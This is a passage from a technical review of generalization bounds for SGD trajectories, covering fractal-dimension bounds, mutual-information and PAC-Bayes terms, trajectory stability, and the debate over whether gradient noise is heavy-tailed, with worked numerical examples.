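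$$\sup_{w\in W_S}|\hat R_S(w)-R(w)|\le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_H W_S+1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

The bound contains the Hausdorff dimension of the trajectory from the actual training set. The regularity condition that makes the Hausdorff and box dimensions equal now has to hold only for each trajectory, not for their union, and its constants may differ between trajectories.

This is the corrected form of Theorem 2. The version published in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had a mistake in the theorem's statement and proof, and it imprecisely defined the dimension used in Theorem 1. Şimşekli and colleagues later fixed both problems and acknowledged this in the paper, but did not explain what the mistake in Theorem 2 had been.

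Let the loss bound be 1, $n=50{,}000$, $L=10$, the dimension 1.5 and the failure probability 0.05. Then $\log^2(nL^2)$ is about 238, and the first numerator is 595. With $M=1$, the second numerator is 4.9, and the bound is about 0.22. The formula of Theorem 1 gives 0.03 for the same values, and most of the increase comes from squaring the logarithm. Because 1 is added to the dimension, the bound would still be 0.14 for a trajectory of dimension 0.

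The bound reaches 1 when $\log M$ is near 11,900 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), or roughly a quarter of a nat per training example. For comparison, a uniformly random label from ten classes carries 2.3 nats.

When a network is trained on random labels, $\log M$ must be far larger than a quarter of a nat. Suppose the labels are drawn at random from ten classes, and the run visits a certain network only if that network fits all $n$ labels. A fixed network fits them all with probability $10^{-n}$. If $E$ is the event that the network fits every label and $F$ is the event that the run visits it, then $P(E\cap F)=P(F)$, so $M$ must be at least $10^n$. With 50,000 examples, $\log M$ is then at least 115,000 and the bound is above 3. The bound should be large here, because the gap really is large. However, the theorem requires a single $M$ that holds for all $n$, so it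 does not apply to an algorithm that can fit any number of random labels.

Nobody knows $M$ for ordinary training. Şimşekli and colleagues say that the condition is hard to verify in practice. Verifying it would require knowing how training behaves on fresh training sets, including in very improbable events.

### Total mutual information

In 2022 Hodgkinson and others used a more standard quantity, the total mutual information between the data and the trajectory. Dupuis and colleagues define it as

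$$I_\infty(S,W_S)=\log\,\sup_{E}\frac{P_{S,W_S}(E)}{P_S\otimes P_{W_S}(E)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of an event $E$ that involves both the training set and the trajectory. The denominator is the probability of $E$ when we pair the training set with a trajectory from an independent training set. Ordinary mutual information averages the logarithm of such ratios, whereas total mutual information takes the largest logarithm and so is never smaller.

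Let $E$ be the event that the gap somewhere on the trajectory exceeds the bound. If the trajectory is independent of the data, the argument for fixed sets applies and shows that $E is improbable. For the real trajectory, $E$ is at most $e^{I_\infty}$ times as probable. To bring the failure probability back to $\zeta$, we use the fixed-set bound with $\zeta e^{-I_\infty}$ in place of $\zeta$, which changes $\log(1/\zeta)$ to $\log(1/\zeta)+I_\infty$. The added $I_\infty$ is the data-dependence term in the template inequality. The logarithm of $M$ is nearly the same quantity. Dupuis and colleagues list it in their 2024 comparison as roughly the total mutual information between the data and the covering.

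For the memorising predictor, the ratio is largest for the least likely outcome, in which all 50,000 draws give the same image. The term is therefore $50{,}000\cdot\log 10^6$, or about 691,000 nats.

For SGD on data with a continuous distribution, the term is typically infinite. A run of fixed length has only finitely many possible lists of mini-batches, so a given training set and starting point allow only finitely many trajectories. The real trajectory is among them with probability 1. If different training sets lead to different trajectories, a trajectory from an independent training set is among them with probability 0, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1/0. Even the ordinary mutual information is infinite. For stored images, the term is finite because each image has finitely many bits, but it can still be large.

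According to *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, a main drawback of this whole family of bounds is that their information terms are intractable and can be infinite.

### Slices of equal population risk

The loss-based distance $\rho_S$ removes the Lipschitz constant but causes a problem when the set is random. If $\rho_S(w,w')\le\delta$, the empirical risks of $w$ and $w'$ differ by at most $\delta$, but their population risks may differ by much more, because $\rho_S$ compares $w$ and $w'$ only on the training examples. The random-sign argument avoids this problem for a fixed set, but it does not apply to a trajectory.

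In 2023 Dupuis and colleagues solved the problem by cutting the trajectory into slices. Let $K$ be the whole part of $\sqrt n$. Slice $j$ contains the points of the trajectory whose population risk lies between $jB/K$ and $(j+1)B/K$. With 50,000 examples and $B=1$ there are 223 intervals, each about 0.0045 wide. Within a slice the population risks are nearly equal by construction, so it is enough to cover each slice separately and control the gap at the centres. With probability at least $1-\eta-\gamma$ and for all $\delta$ below an unknown threshold,

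$$\sup_{w\in W_S}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\le\frac{B}{\sqrt n-1}+\delta+B\sqrt{\frac2n\Bigl((d(S)+\epsilon)\log\tfrac2\delta+\log\tfrac{\sqrt n}{\eta}+I\Bigr)}.$$

Here $d(S)$ is the loss-based dimension of the trajectory, and $I$ is the largest total mutual information between the data and the centres for any one slice.

If we assume that $\delta=1/\sqrt n$ is below the threshold and ignore $\epsilon$, the bound is about 0.035 for $\eta=0.05$, a dimension of 1.5 and $I=0$. It reaches 1 when $I$ is about 24,500, or half a nat per example. But $I$ is even harder to compute than the total mutual information of the trajectory, because the slices depend on the population risk, which is unknown. The centres depend on the data through both the trajectory and the distance, so $I$ can be positive even for a set fixed in advance.

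Dupuis and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem with the simpler term $I_\infty(S,W_S)$, under an assumption they call geometric stability. The assumption compares two coverings of the same slice, one using the distance computed from all $n$ examples and the other using the distance computed from $n-1$ of them. It must be possible to choose the coverings so that each centre of one has a partner in the other whose loss differs by at most $\beta/n^\alpha$ on every possible example, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 3/2. This limits how much the covering changes when the distance changes, but not how much the trajectory changes when the training data change, so the assumption simplifies the information term but cannot remove it.

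Both the leading term and the square root now shrink more slowly, like $n^{-\alpha/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For $\alpha=1$, $\beta$ close to 0 and the other numbers as before, the bound is about 0.18 with no mutual information and reaches 1 at about 2,200 nats, a tenth or less of what the first theorem allows. Raising $\alpha$ towards 3/2 brings the rate close to $n^{-1/2}$, but the theorem then holds only for very large $n$. At $\alpha=1.4$, $n$ must be at least 65,536, which is more examples than CIFAR-10 has. A year later, Dupuis and colleagues themselves called the assumption intricate and apparently hard to verify.

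### A prior over sets

Their replacement uses PAC-Bayesian theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). This theory usually compares two probability distributions over weight vectors: a prior, which may not depend on the training set, and a posterior, which may. The bound on the generalisation gap grows with the distance between them. Dupuis and colleagues apply the same theorems to distributions over sets of weight vectors. The posterior $\rho_S$ is the distribution of the trajectory when the algorithm trains on $S$, and the prior $\pi$ is any distribution over trajectories that does not depend on $S$. The main assumption is that $\rho_S$ has a density with respect to $\pi$.

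For a set $W$, consider the quantity

$$\Phi(W,S)=\lambda\Bigl[\sup_{w\in W}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)-2\operatorname{Rad}_S(W)\Bigr],$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number. If we draw $W$ from the prior, it is independent of $S$, and the argument with random signs shows that $\Phi$ has an expectation of at most 0. Replacing one training example changes $\Phi$ by at most $3\lambda B/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality the expectation of $e^{\Phi}$ is at most $\exp(9\lambda^2B^2/8n)$. The real trajectory comes from the posterior. To pass from one distribution to the other, we divide $e^\Phi$ by the density ratio $\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(W)$ and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the data and the trajectory,

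$$\sup_{w\in W}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\le 2\operatorname{Rad}_S(W)+\frac{\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(W)+\log(1/\zeta)}{\lambda}+\frac{9\lambda B^2}{8n}.$$

The Rademacher complexity is computed for the trajectory itself, on the actual training set. The covering argument then proceeds as for a fixed set, with either the Euclidean or the loss-based distance. The version with the loss-based dimension has the rate $n^{-1/2}$. For this version, Dupuis and colleagues replace geometric stability with the assumption that the covering numbers approach their limiting growth at a speed that does not depend on $n$.

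The density ratio measures how much more likely the observed trajectory is under training on $S$ than under the prior. For the memorising predictor, a uniform prior over all the candidates gives a log ratio of about 198,500. This is the logarithm of the number of candidates, which also appears in the union bound over all of them. We can therefore regard the prior as giving unequal weights to the trajectories in a union bound, so that those we expect add less to the bound than surprising ones.

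If we average the posterior over all training sets and use the result as the prior, the log ratio never exceeds the total mutual information and can be much smaller. In the same example, the log ratio is typically about 195,000, while the total mutual information is 691,000 because it depends on an outcome that practically never happens. But this prior depends on the data distribution, which is unknown. We can use any other prior, but the ratio will be larger. For SGD on continuous data no prior helps, because a single distribution cannot give positive probability to each of uncountably many different trajectories.

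The framework also gives a lower bound for data-dependent sets. On average over the algorithm's randomness, the worst absolute gap is at least half the Rademacher complexity, minus the information term and terms that shrink with $n$. A complex trajectory therefore guarantees a large gap somewhere along it only if the trajectory depends little on the data. If the dependence is strong, the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is large, so neither is informative.

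### Noise that makes the term finite

The density ratio becomes tractable when the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of its own. In Langevin dynamics, a continuous-time model of noisy gradient descent, the weights follow

$$dW_t=-\nabla\hat R_S(W_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. As prior, take the same equation without the gradient, so that the weights merely diffuse from the same starting point. Girsanov's theorem, which compares random paths with the same noise and different drift, then gives the average log ratio exactly:

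$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)=\frac1{2\sigma^2}\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\hat R_S(W_t)\|^2\,dt.$$

One can estimate the right side from simulated runs. It is small if the gradients are small or the noise is strong. With more noise, a trajectory contains less information about the gradients and hence about the data.

A second choice of prior follows the gradient of the population risk. The integral then contains the squared difference between the population and empirical gradients, which tends to shrink as the training set grows. For a Lipschitz loss, it adds a term of order $\beta TL^2/n$ to the bound on the gap, where $\beta=2/\sigma^2$. We can't simulate this prior, but we don't need to, because the estimate contains only $L$, $T$, $\beta$ and $n$. Dupuis and colleagues also bound the Rademacher complexity of the path. This complexity bound depends only logarithmically on the number of weights,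 and the information term dominates the total.

For the discrete version, which adds Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta_k/\beta$ to every weight after a gradient step of size $\eta_k$, the result with gradients of length at most $L$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{k\le T}\bigl(R(w_k)-\hat R_S(w_k)\bigr)\Bigr]\le2B\sqrt{\frac{4\log(T/\zeta)+\beta L^2\sum_k\eta_k}{2n}}.$$

The expectation is over the algorithm's randomness, and the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the training set. It contains no dimension and no unknown information term, and it does not require convexity.

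The bound is useful only with a great deal of noise. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, $L=10$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, it is below 1 only if $\beta$ is below about 2.5, which means noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 on every weight at every step. In a network with 1.65 million weights, the noise vector in one step has length about 115, while the gradient step has length at most 0.1. Such a network seems very unlikely to train successfully under that much noise. Real gradients may be much shorter than the limit $L$, and the more precise form of the theorem uses their actual average squared length, which would allow less noise. Even then, the theorem does not cover plain SGD, because it changes the algorithm to make the data-dependence term computable.

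### Counting the length of a description

Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, derive a similar term from the theory of data compression. They consider many independent training runs, each on its own training set, and a code book of substitute networks fixed before any data are seen. Each run has a rate of $R$ nats, which may depend on its training set and on the network it produced. The total of these rates determines how many entries of the code book can be searched for a list of substitutes. The algorithm is compressible at these rates if the search nearly always finds substitutes whose squared gaps are, on average, at most $\epsilon$ below those of the original networks.

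For a compressible algorithm, the gap is at most about $\sqrt{2\sigma^2R/n+\epsilon}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic terms. Here $\sigma$ measures the spread of the loss and is ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. The memorising predictor takes about 195,000 nats to describe, so its bound is 1.4, practically the same as the union bound gives. An earlier version of the theory gave all runs the same budget, so its bounds depended only on the unknown data distribution and not on the particular training set.

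Sefidgaran and Zaidi recover several PAC-Bayesian and dimension-based bounds as special cases. For trajectories they bound the average gap, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the worst case. Their complexity measure is a rate-distortion function, the fewest nats needed to describe a random object to within a given error. The rate at which this number grows as the permitted error shrinks defines a kind of dimension. On this view, covering numbers and information terms appear in the same sum because both are lengths of descriptions. The approach does not make them easier to compute for SGD, because the shortest description depends on how training behaves over all data sets.

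### Stability of the whole trajectory

The most recent fix, *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025, revised in 2026), removes the information term. It starts from algorithmic stability, the classical idea that an algorithm generalises if changing one training example barely changes its output. In 2019, Foster and others extended this idea from single outputs to data-dependent sets, but they did not account for the algorithm's own randomness. Evaluating the modified Rademacher complexity in their bounds would also take a number of training runs exponential in $n$.

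The new assumption, which Leroux and colleagues call trajectory stability, concerns two training sets that differ in $J$ examples, with the same random choices in both runs. For any rule that picks a point on the first trajectory, there must be a rule that picks a point on the second such that the losses of the two points on any given example differ by at most $J\beta_n$, on average over the random choices. The two points can come from different steps.

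The proof splits the training set into blocks of $J$ examples. Take one block, replace its examples with fresh ones and train again. The point with the largest gap on the original trajectory has a partner on the new trajectory, and switching to the partner costs at most $2J\beta_n$. The new trajectory is independent of the original block, so on these $J$ examples the argument with random signs works again. This gives

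$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{w\in W_S}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\Bigr]\le2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Rad}_J(W_S)\bigr]+2J\beta_n,$$

where $\operatorname{Rad}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity on $J$ fresh examples. With $J=1$ and a single output, this is the classical stability bound up to a factor of 2. For a fixed set, $\beta_n$ is 0, and $J=n$ gives the usual Rademacher bound.

Between these extremes, a larger block averages over more examples but disturbs the trajectory more. The Rademacher term shrinks like $1/\sqrt J$, and the stability term grows like $J\beta_n$. They balance at $J=\beta_n^{-2/3}$, where both are of order $\beta_n^{1/3}$. A covering argument then gives, for all $\delta$ below an unknown threshold,

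$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{w\in W_S}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\Bigr]\le2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac Bn+\delta L_S+\beta_n^{1/3}\Bigl(1+B\sqrt{4\,\dim_B W_S\,\log\tfrac1\delta}\Bigr)\right].$$

The Lipschitz constant $L_S$ has to hold only on the trajectory, but it must hold there for every possible example. The same method gives versions of the bound with other complexity measures for finite sets.

The stability parameter $\beta_n$ multiplies the dimension term, whereas the information terms are added to it. In the most favourable case the paper discusses, $\beta_n$ is of order $1/n$ and the bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$. With $\beta_n=1/n$ and the usual numbers (50,000 examples, a loss bound of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 10, dimension 1.5 and $\delta=1/2{,}236$), the bound is about 0.43. It reaches 1 when $\beta_n$ is about $13/n$. The theorem bounds only the expected worst-case gap, so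 it gives no high-probability guarantee for a particular run. The loss-based distance does not fit into the framework so far.

### Which algorithms are stable enough?

The memorising predictor fails the test, as it should. Replacing one training example raises the loss on the old one from 0 to 1, so $\beta_n$ is 1 and the bound is at least 2.

For SGD, *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* derives trajectory stability from the stability of the individual iterates. If replacing one example moves the $k$-th iterate by at most $\delta_k$ on average, then $\beta_n\le L\sum_k\delta_k$. The sum appears because the largest deviation along the trajectory is bounded by the total of all deviations, which is valid but loose.

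When the loss is convex, smooth and Lipschitz, known results give $\delta_k$ of order $k/n$, so $\beta_n$ is of order $T^2/n$ after $T$ updates. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but a second result covers non-convex losses for SGD that uses one example per update and projects the weights back into a ball after each step. It requires the step size to fall at least as fast as $c/k$, where $c<1/G$ and $G$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Under these conditions, $\beta_n$ is of order $T^{1+a}/n$, with $a=Gc/(Gc+1)$ between 0 and ½.

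To see what these orders mean, we can use a simpler bound for a list of $T$ iterates. By Massart's lemma, the main inequality becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{J}}+2J\beta_n$$

for a loss between 0 and 1, and the best $J$ makes it about $4.8\,(\beta_n\log T)^{1/3}$. If we set the unknown constants to 1 and take $n=50{,}000$, the convex case gives a bound below 1 for at most 13 updates. In the non-convex case, with $a$ near 0, the limit is about 100 updates. A single pass through the data at one example per update takes 50,000. The true constants could move these limits considerably, but hardly far enough to cover a normal training run.

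Both results also concern finite lists, which have dimension 0. The proved value of $\beta_n$ grows as the list grows towards an infinite trajectory. The only sets of positive dimension for which the paper proves its assumption are those that do not depend on the data, so the theorem with the box dimension has not yet been shown to apply to any algorithm.

The paper estimates $\beta_n$ for two real networks: a vision transformer with 1.2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, with 0.2 million parameters on handwritten digits converted to graphs. Starting from a trained network, each run made 500 further updates on data that the network had not seen. A parallel run did the same with 50 of the training examples replaced. The researchers matched each iterate of one run with the closest iterate of the other, measured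 by the zero-one loss, and averaged over five random seeds. The estimates of $\beta_n$ lie between 0.000064 and 0.00055.

With these estimates, the simpler bound ranges from 0.48 to 1.05 and is below 1 in six of the eight settings, while the measured worst-case gaps are between 0.046 and 0.128. In the paper's formula for the best block size, $\log T$ has the exponent $-1/3$, but differentiating the bound gives $+1/3$. The reported values match the smaller blocks that the paper's formula gives. With the correct block size, the same estimates give bounds of about 0.35 to 0.72, below 1 in all eight settings. The bound uses the number of iterates and does not involve any dimension.

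The estimates of $\beta_n$ behind these numbers are too optimistic, though the numbers would be remarkable for a worst-case bound if the estimates were reliable. The assumption has to hold for every possible example, and the experiment could check only a few hundred, as the paper acknowledges. The text also describes taking the largest difference in loss over the examples, but the algorithm in the appendix averages over them. Under the zero-one loss, the largest difference in any run is either 0 or 1, so a mean over five seeds, divided by 50, could not lie strictly between 0 and 0.004. The reported values must therefore be averages over examples. If the matched networks disagreed on just one possible example in one run out of ten, $\beta_n$ would be at least 0.002, and the bound would be about 1.1.

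## Heavy-tailed noise and the dimension of a continuous-time path

The covering bounds are useful only if the trajectory has a small dimension. Şimşekli and colleagues obtained one by replacing SGD with a random process in continuous time, because probability theorists had already worked out the dimension of such paths. In their model the weights follow the stochastic differential equation

$$dW_t=-\nabla f(W_t)\,dt+\Sigma_B\,dB_t+\Sigma_L\,dL_t^{\alpha},$$

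where $f$ is the training loss. The first term moves the weights down the gradient. The second adds Brownian motion, which is continuous and has Gaussian increments, and the third adds an alpha-stable Lévy motion, which moves by jumps. The matrices $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_L$ set the strength of the two kinds of noise. Both may depend on the current weights, and so may $\alpha$, which says how heavy-tailed the jumps are.

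### Stable distributions and the tail index

The sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian. Stable distributions share this property. A symmetric one has the characteristic function

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{i\omega X}=\exp(-|\sigma\omega|^\alpha),\qquad 0<\alpha\le2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a scale and $\alpha$ is the tail index. Adding $K$ independent copies multiplies the exponent by $K$, which has the same effect as multiplying $\sigma$ by $K^{1/\alpha}$. A sum of 100 copies is therefore typically 10 times as large as one copy if $\alpha=2$, about 22 times if $\alpha=1.5$ and 100 times if $\alpha=1$.

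When $\alpha=2$, the distribution is Gaussian. For smaller $\alpha$, the variance is infinite, and the probability of a value beyond $x$ falls only like $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\sigma=1$, about one value in 16 exceeds 10 in absolute value when $\alpha=1$ (the Cauchy distribution), compared with fewer than one in 100 billion when $\alpha=2$.

A suitably rescaled sum of many independent variables with finite variance is nearly Gaussian, by the ordinary central limit theorem. When the variance is infinite and the tails follow a power law, the generalised central limit theorem gives an $\alpha$-stable limit with $\alpha<2$. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) used the generalised theorem to argue that gradient noise, which averages over the examples in a mini-batch, should be $\alpha$-stable.

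### Why a path with jumps needs fewer balls

A Lévy process has independent increments whose distribution depends only on the length of the time interval. For an alpha-stable process, the typical displacement in time $t$ is proportional to $t^{1/\alpha}$. In an interval of length $\delta^{\alpha}$, the path therefore typically moves about $\delta$, so one ball of radius $\delta$ covers most of that part of the path. There are $\delta^{-\alpha}$ such intervals between time 0 and time 1. The path also makes about $\delta^{-\alpha}$ jumps longer than $\delta$, but each needs only about one more ball, however long it is, because the path skips the points in between. The total number of balls is of order $\delta^{-\alpha}$, which suggests a dimension of $\alpha$.

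This is the exact Hausdorff dimension when there are at least two weights. With only one weight, the dimension cannot exceed 1. The table shows the consequences for three values of $\alpha$, ignoring constant factors in the counts. The last column uses the formula from Theorem 2 of Şimşekli and colleagues, again with 50,000 examples, a Lipschitz constant of 10 and no data dependence.

| Tail index | Shape of the path | Balls of radius 0.01 | Balls of radius 1/2,236 | Bound on the gap |
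|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | continuous and very rough | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | clusters joined by jumps | 1,000 | 106,000 | 0.22 |
| 1 | tight clusters, long jumps | 100 | 2,236 | 0.20 |

A Brownian path has dimension 2 even in a space of 1.65 million dimensions. Nearly all of the reduction from the parameter count therefore comes from modelling training as a single path of this kind. Heavy tails can only lower the dimension from 2 towards 0. Since the formula contains the dimension plus 1, they reduce the bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt3$ if everything else stays the same.

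Şimşekli and colleagues tested the effect of $\alpha$ in a simulation with ten weights. They ran stable processes that did not depend on the data, recorded 1,000 steps of each, and measured the largest generalisation gap of a logistic regression along the path. The gap fell as $\alpha$ fell, for every sample size they tried. This supports the geometric argument in a case where the data-dependence term is zero.

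### From stable paths to training

The noise in training may change with the weights, so Şimşekli and colleagues use the larger class of Feller processes. Those they consider behave near each point like a Lévy process, but the drift, the Brownian part and the distribution of jumps may differ from point to point. The behaviour near one point $w_S$ is described by a function $\psi_S$, defined for a Lévy process by $\mathbb{E}\,e^{i\langle\xi,L_t\rangle}=e^{-t\psi_S(\xi)}$. Its upper Blumenthal-Getoor index is

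$$\beta_S=\inf\Bigl\{\lambda\ge0:\ \lim_{\|\xi\|\to\infty}\frac{|\psi_S(\xi)|}{\|\xi\|^\lambda}=0\Bigr\}.$$

For a stable process, $\psi_S(\xi)=\|\xi\|^\alpha$, so the index is $\alpha$. A 1998 theorem by Schilling gives $\dim_H W_S\le\beta_S$ with probability 1 if the difference between the process and its local version at $w_S$ is sufficiently regular.

Brownian motion contributes a term proportional to $\|\xi\|^2$, so any amount of it raises the index to 2. A smaller index therefore requires assuming that the noise near the minimum has no Gaussian part. The regularity condition is also severe. It requires an expression that includes the gradient of the training loss to have partial derivatives up to order $d+1$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The networks in the experiments use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so their gradients are not even continuous everywhere.

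The index is determined by large $\xi$, which corresponds to small displacements. If we delete every jump longer than 1 from a stable path, we remove only finitely many jumps in a finite time. The remaining process has no heavy tail, but it has the same index and dimension. Conversely, a process that makes a few enormous jumps and otherwise stands still has dimension 0. We can infer the dimension of a stable process from its tail because the same $\alpha$ governs its large and small jumps. For other processes, the tail and the dimension need not be related.

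### The VGG experiment

Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation or dropout. The networks had 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 million to 20 million parameters. Step sizes ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 and batch sizes from 32 to 256, and each run made 100 passes through the training set.

They took $w_S$ to be the local minimum SGD found, and assumed that the process near it was a pure Lévy motion with one tail index per layer. The Blumenthal-Getoor index is then the largest of these tail indices. They estimated each layer's index from the iterates of the last epoch and compared the largest value with the difference between training and test accuracy.

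The generalisation gap rose with the estimated index across depths, step sizes and batch sizes. The 4-layer network had the fewest parameters but a much higher index and a much larger gap than the others. The ratio of step size to batch size, an older predictor, worked only for the networks with 16 and 19 layers.

Some of the estimates were above 2, although no stable distribution has such an index. Şimşekli and colleagues call this an artifact of the estimator, and *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) also cut its VGG estimates off at 2 for plotting. The estimator, which Mohammadi and others published in 2015, compares the typical size of sums of $K$ values with that of single values and finds $\alpha$ by assuming that the sums are larger by a factor of $K^{1/\alpha}$. Random error alone will put some estimates for Gaussian data above 2. The formula also assumes that the values are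 independent, but successive iterates depend on each other. If they tend to cancel, the sums grow too slowly and the estimate goes above 2, while iterates that reinforce each other bring it below 2 even without a heavy tail.

So the experiment shows that a statistic of the late iterates predicts the gap, but it's weaker evidence that the statistic is a dimension. Some runs also may not have reached a minimum. At the smallest step size and largest batch size, all 100 epochs cover about 0.2 units of time in the continuous-time model, compared with about 195 at the largest step size.

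### A measure based on the Fourier transform

Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, estimate the tail index differently. For each weight, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its values in successive epochs and treat these log-ratios as draws from a stable distribution. The characteristic function $\phi$ of this distribution satisfies $|\phi(u)|^2=\exp(-2|\sigma u|^\alpha)$, so plotting $\log(-\log|\phi(u)|^2)$ against $\log u$ gives a straight line with slope $\alpha$. They use this slope as their measure.

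The experiments used convolutional networks, including a modified AlexNet, trained for up to 100 epochs on three image datasets. The Kendall rank correlation between the measure and the gap was 0.680 on CIFAR-10, 0.672 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.551 on MNIST (handwritten digits). Without ties, a coefficient of 0.680 means the measure orders 84% of pairs of networks correctly.

Florindo and Misturini describe these as the highest coefficients on all three datasets, but their table gives 0.676 on SVHN for the PAC-Bayes origin measure and 0.546 on MNIST for the PAC-Bayes flatness measure. Such differences are negligible. Most of the SVHN coefficients are multiples of 1/210, which suggests that they compare 21 networks, and reversing a single pair would then change a coefficient by almost 0.01. The lead on CIFAR-10 is larger, 0.680 against 0.613. The correlation also depends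 on which layers the measure includes, with deeper layers generally doing better, so the results could be too favourable if they chose the layers after seeing the generalisation gaps.

They also built an optimiser that reduces the Fourier magnitudes of each layer's weights. The optimiser lowered the measure while keeping the error rate competitive. A direct test of the theory would need to check whether lowering the measure also lowers the generalisation gap.

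None of this establishes the dimension of a path. The log-ratios of the weights could follow a stable distribution without the weights following a stable process, and the distribution of many weights at a single time need not resemble the distribution of one weight's changes over time.

### Is gradient noise heavy-tailed?

The same distinction is central to the dispute over gradient noise. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, held a network's weights fixed and recorded its gradients on 5,000 mini-batches. This let them separate the variation across parameters within one mini-batch from the variation in one parameter's gradient across mini-batches, and only the latter is noise from mini-batch sampling.

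Xie and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100. The gradients across parameters passed a test for a power law in 81.8% of the iterations. Across mini-batches, no parameter's gradients passed that test, and 66.8% of parameters passed a test for a Gaussian distribution. They conclude that the earlier studies had measured differences in scale between parameters.

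For example, suppose every coordinate of the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 100 for a randomly placed 1% of coordinates and 1 for the rest. Sums of 100 coordinates are then typically about 46 times as large as single coordinates, whereas the factor would be 10 if all the standard deviations were equal. The estimator based on sums therefore returns $\alpha\approx1.2$, even though the noise is Gaussian in every coordinate.

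Other tests also gave little support for stable noise. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four diagnostics to gradient noise on three image tasks and found no heavy tails. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concluded that the noise is neither Gaussian nor stable, although it is close to Gaussian early in training when batches exceed 256.

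With a finite training set and fixed weights, there are only finitely many possible mini-batch gradients, so their variance is finite. Oowada and Iiduka (2026) make this point in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, but add that the bounds on the noise may grow with the size of the dataset if the underlying population is heavy-tailed.

One reply is that the iterates can be heavy-tailed even if the gradient noise is not. In linear regression, each SGD step multiplies the current weights by a random matrix, and a run of unlucky factors can carry them very far. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) gives the one-weight example

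$$W_{k+1}=\bigl(1-\tfrac12X_k^2\bigr)W_k-\tfrac12X_kY_k,$$

where $X_k$ and $Y_k$ are standard Gaussian. The long-run distribution of $W_k$ has a power-law tail with exponent about 2.90. For regression with fresh Gaussian data at every step, larger steps or smaller batches make the tail heavier.

Lehman Pavasovic, Durmus and Simsekli (2023), in *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this to finite training sets. For quadratic and some strongly convex losses, they showed that the probability of an iterate beyond distance $t$ lies between

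$$\frac{c_1}{t^\alpha}-\frac{D_n}{t}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c_2}{t^\alpha}+\frac{D_n}{t},$$

up to constants. Here $D_n$ is the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the true data distribution, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The tail therefore looks more like a power law with more data. For a fixed $n$ and $\alpha>1$, however, the error term is larger than the power law at large $t$.

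This reply explains why researchers observe large iterates, but it does not justify the claimed dimension. The exponent, 2.90, is above 2, so the variance is finite. In this example the weights also become large through many multiplications, whereas the stable model requires a particular pattern of small jumps. The finite-data objection rules out a true stable tail, but a path with bounded jumps could still have an index below 2.

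The evidence for heavy tails is stronger in language models. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) report that a noise model allowing infinite variance fits experiments on pretraining GPT-2, an early language model. They attribute the heavy tails in language modelling to words having very uneven frequencies, and describe gradient noise in computer vision as more concentrated. This is awkward for the dimension theory because its main experiments use images.

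### Does the equation describe SGD?

Researchers usually justify a stochastic differential equation for SGD by a weak approximation. As *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) defines it, this means that for every function $g$ of at most polynomial growth,

$$\max_k\bigl|\mathbb{E}\,g(w_k)-\mathbb{E}\,g(W_{k\eta})\bigr|\le C\eta^q,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q$ is the order of the approximation. The condition compares expectations at one time after another. It says nothing about the shape of the path, and a random walk with coin-flip steps can approximate Brownian motion in this sense even though it visits only finitely many points. Lu (2025), in *First and Second Order Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent Methods with Momentum*, extended such results to SGD with momentum and varying step sizes, again for expectations.

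The approximation also becomes less accurate at large step sizes. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) considers one weight with loss $kw^2/2$ and Gaussian gradient noise. The long-run variance of SGD is $2/(2-\eta k)$ times what the continuous equation predicts. The ratio is close to 1 for small steps, 2 at $\eta k=1$ and 20 at $\eta k=1.9$. Beyond $\eta k=2$, SGD diverges while the equation still predicts a finite variance.

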